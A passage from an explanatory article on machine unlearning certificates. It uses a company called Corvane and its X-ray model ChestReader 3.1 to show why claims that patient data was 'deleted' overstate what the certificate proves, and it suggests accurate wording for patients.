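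Some events that void the certificate are unrelated to better attacks. A stronger attack would make the test result out of date but would not invalidate a correct proof. A certificate based only on attacks would therefore need an expiry date. The EDPB notes that re-identification usually gets easier over time and recommends periodic reassessment.

The last line covers what the patient may care about most. Half of the authorities that answered the EDPB's survey had concerns about how controllers delete data from backups, and the EDPB recommends that controllers verify erasure and be able to demonstrate it. Corvane needs separate evidence that the patient's data was deleted from backups. The certificate excludes other people's privacy because *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that can expose people whose data remains, even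 after perfect retraining.

### "The data have been deleted"

Corvane's sales department might prefer a shorter statement. The words in bold go beyond the evidence:

"**The data** have been **deleted**."

| Words | What a patient would understand | What the certificate supports |
|---|---|---|
| **The data** | Everything the company holds about me | 14 listed files |
| have been | The work is finished | The program ran on 12 November 2026 and produced version 3.1 |
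| **deleted** | Nothing is left anywhere | Under the stated assumptions, the files' influence on one version is small enough to limit every test |

The word "deleted" would be unsupported even if ε and δ were both zero, because the certificate doesn't cover the files in storage. "Deleted from the model" would be better, but it would still imply that the data has no influence on the model, when the certificate only limits that influence.

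Loose wording can also cause legal trouble. In the anonymisation draft, the EDPB tells controllers to avoid ambiguous or misleading statements, and not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. The Irish authority may ask a company to pause a launch if the company offers high-level statements of compliance without evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *Irish Supervisory Authority DPC Publishes AI Insights Report* (2026).

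Few patients will read an eleven-line certificate, so Corvane also needs a short, accurate version. It could write: "We have limited the influence of 14 of your X-rays on ChestReader 3.1. As a result, someone who thought there was a 1% chance we had used them should almost never be able to raise that estimate above about 3% by examining this version. This does not cover older versions of the model or stored copies of your X-rays."
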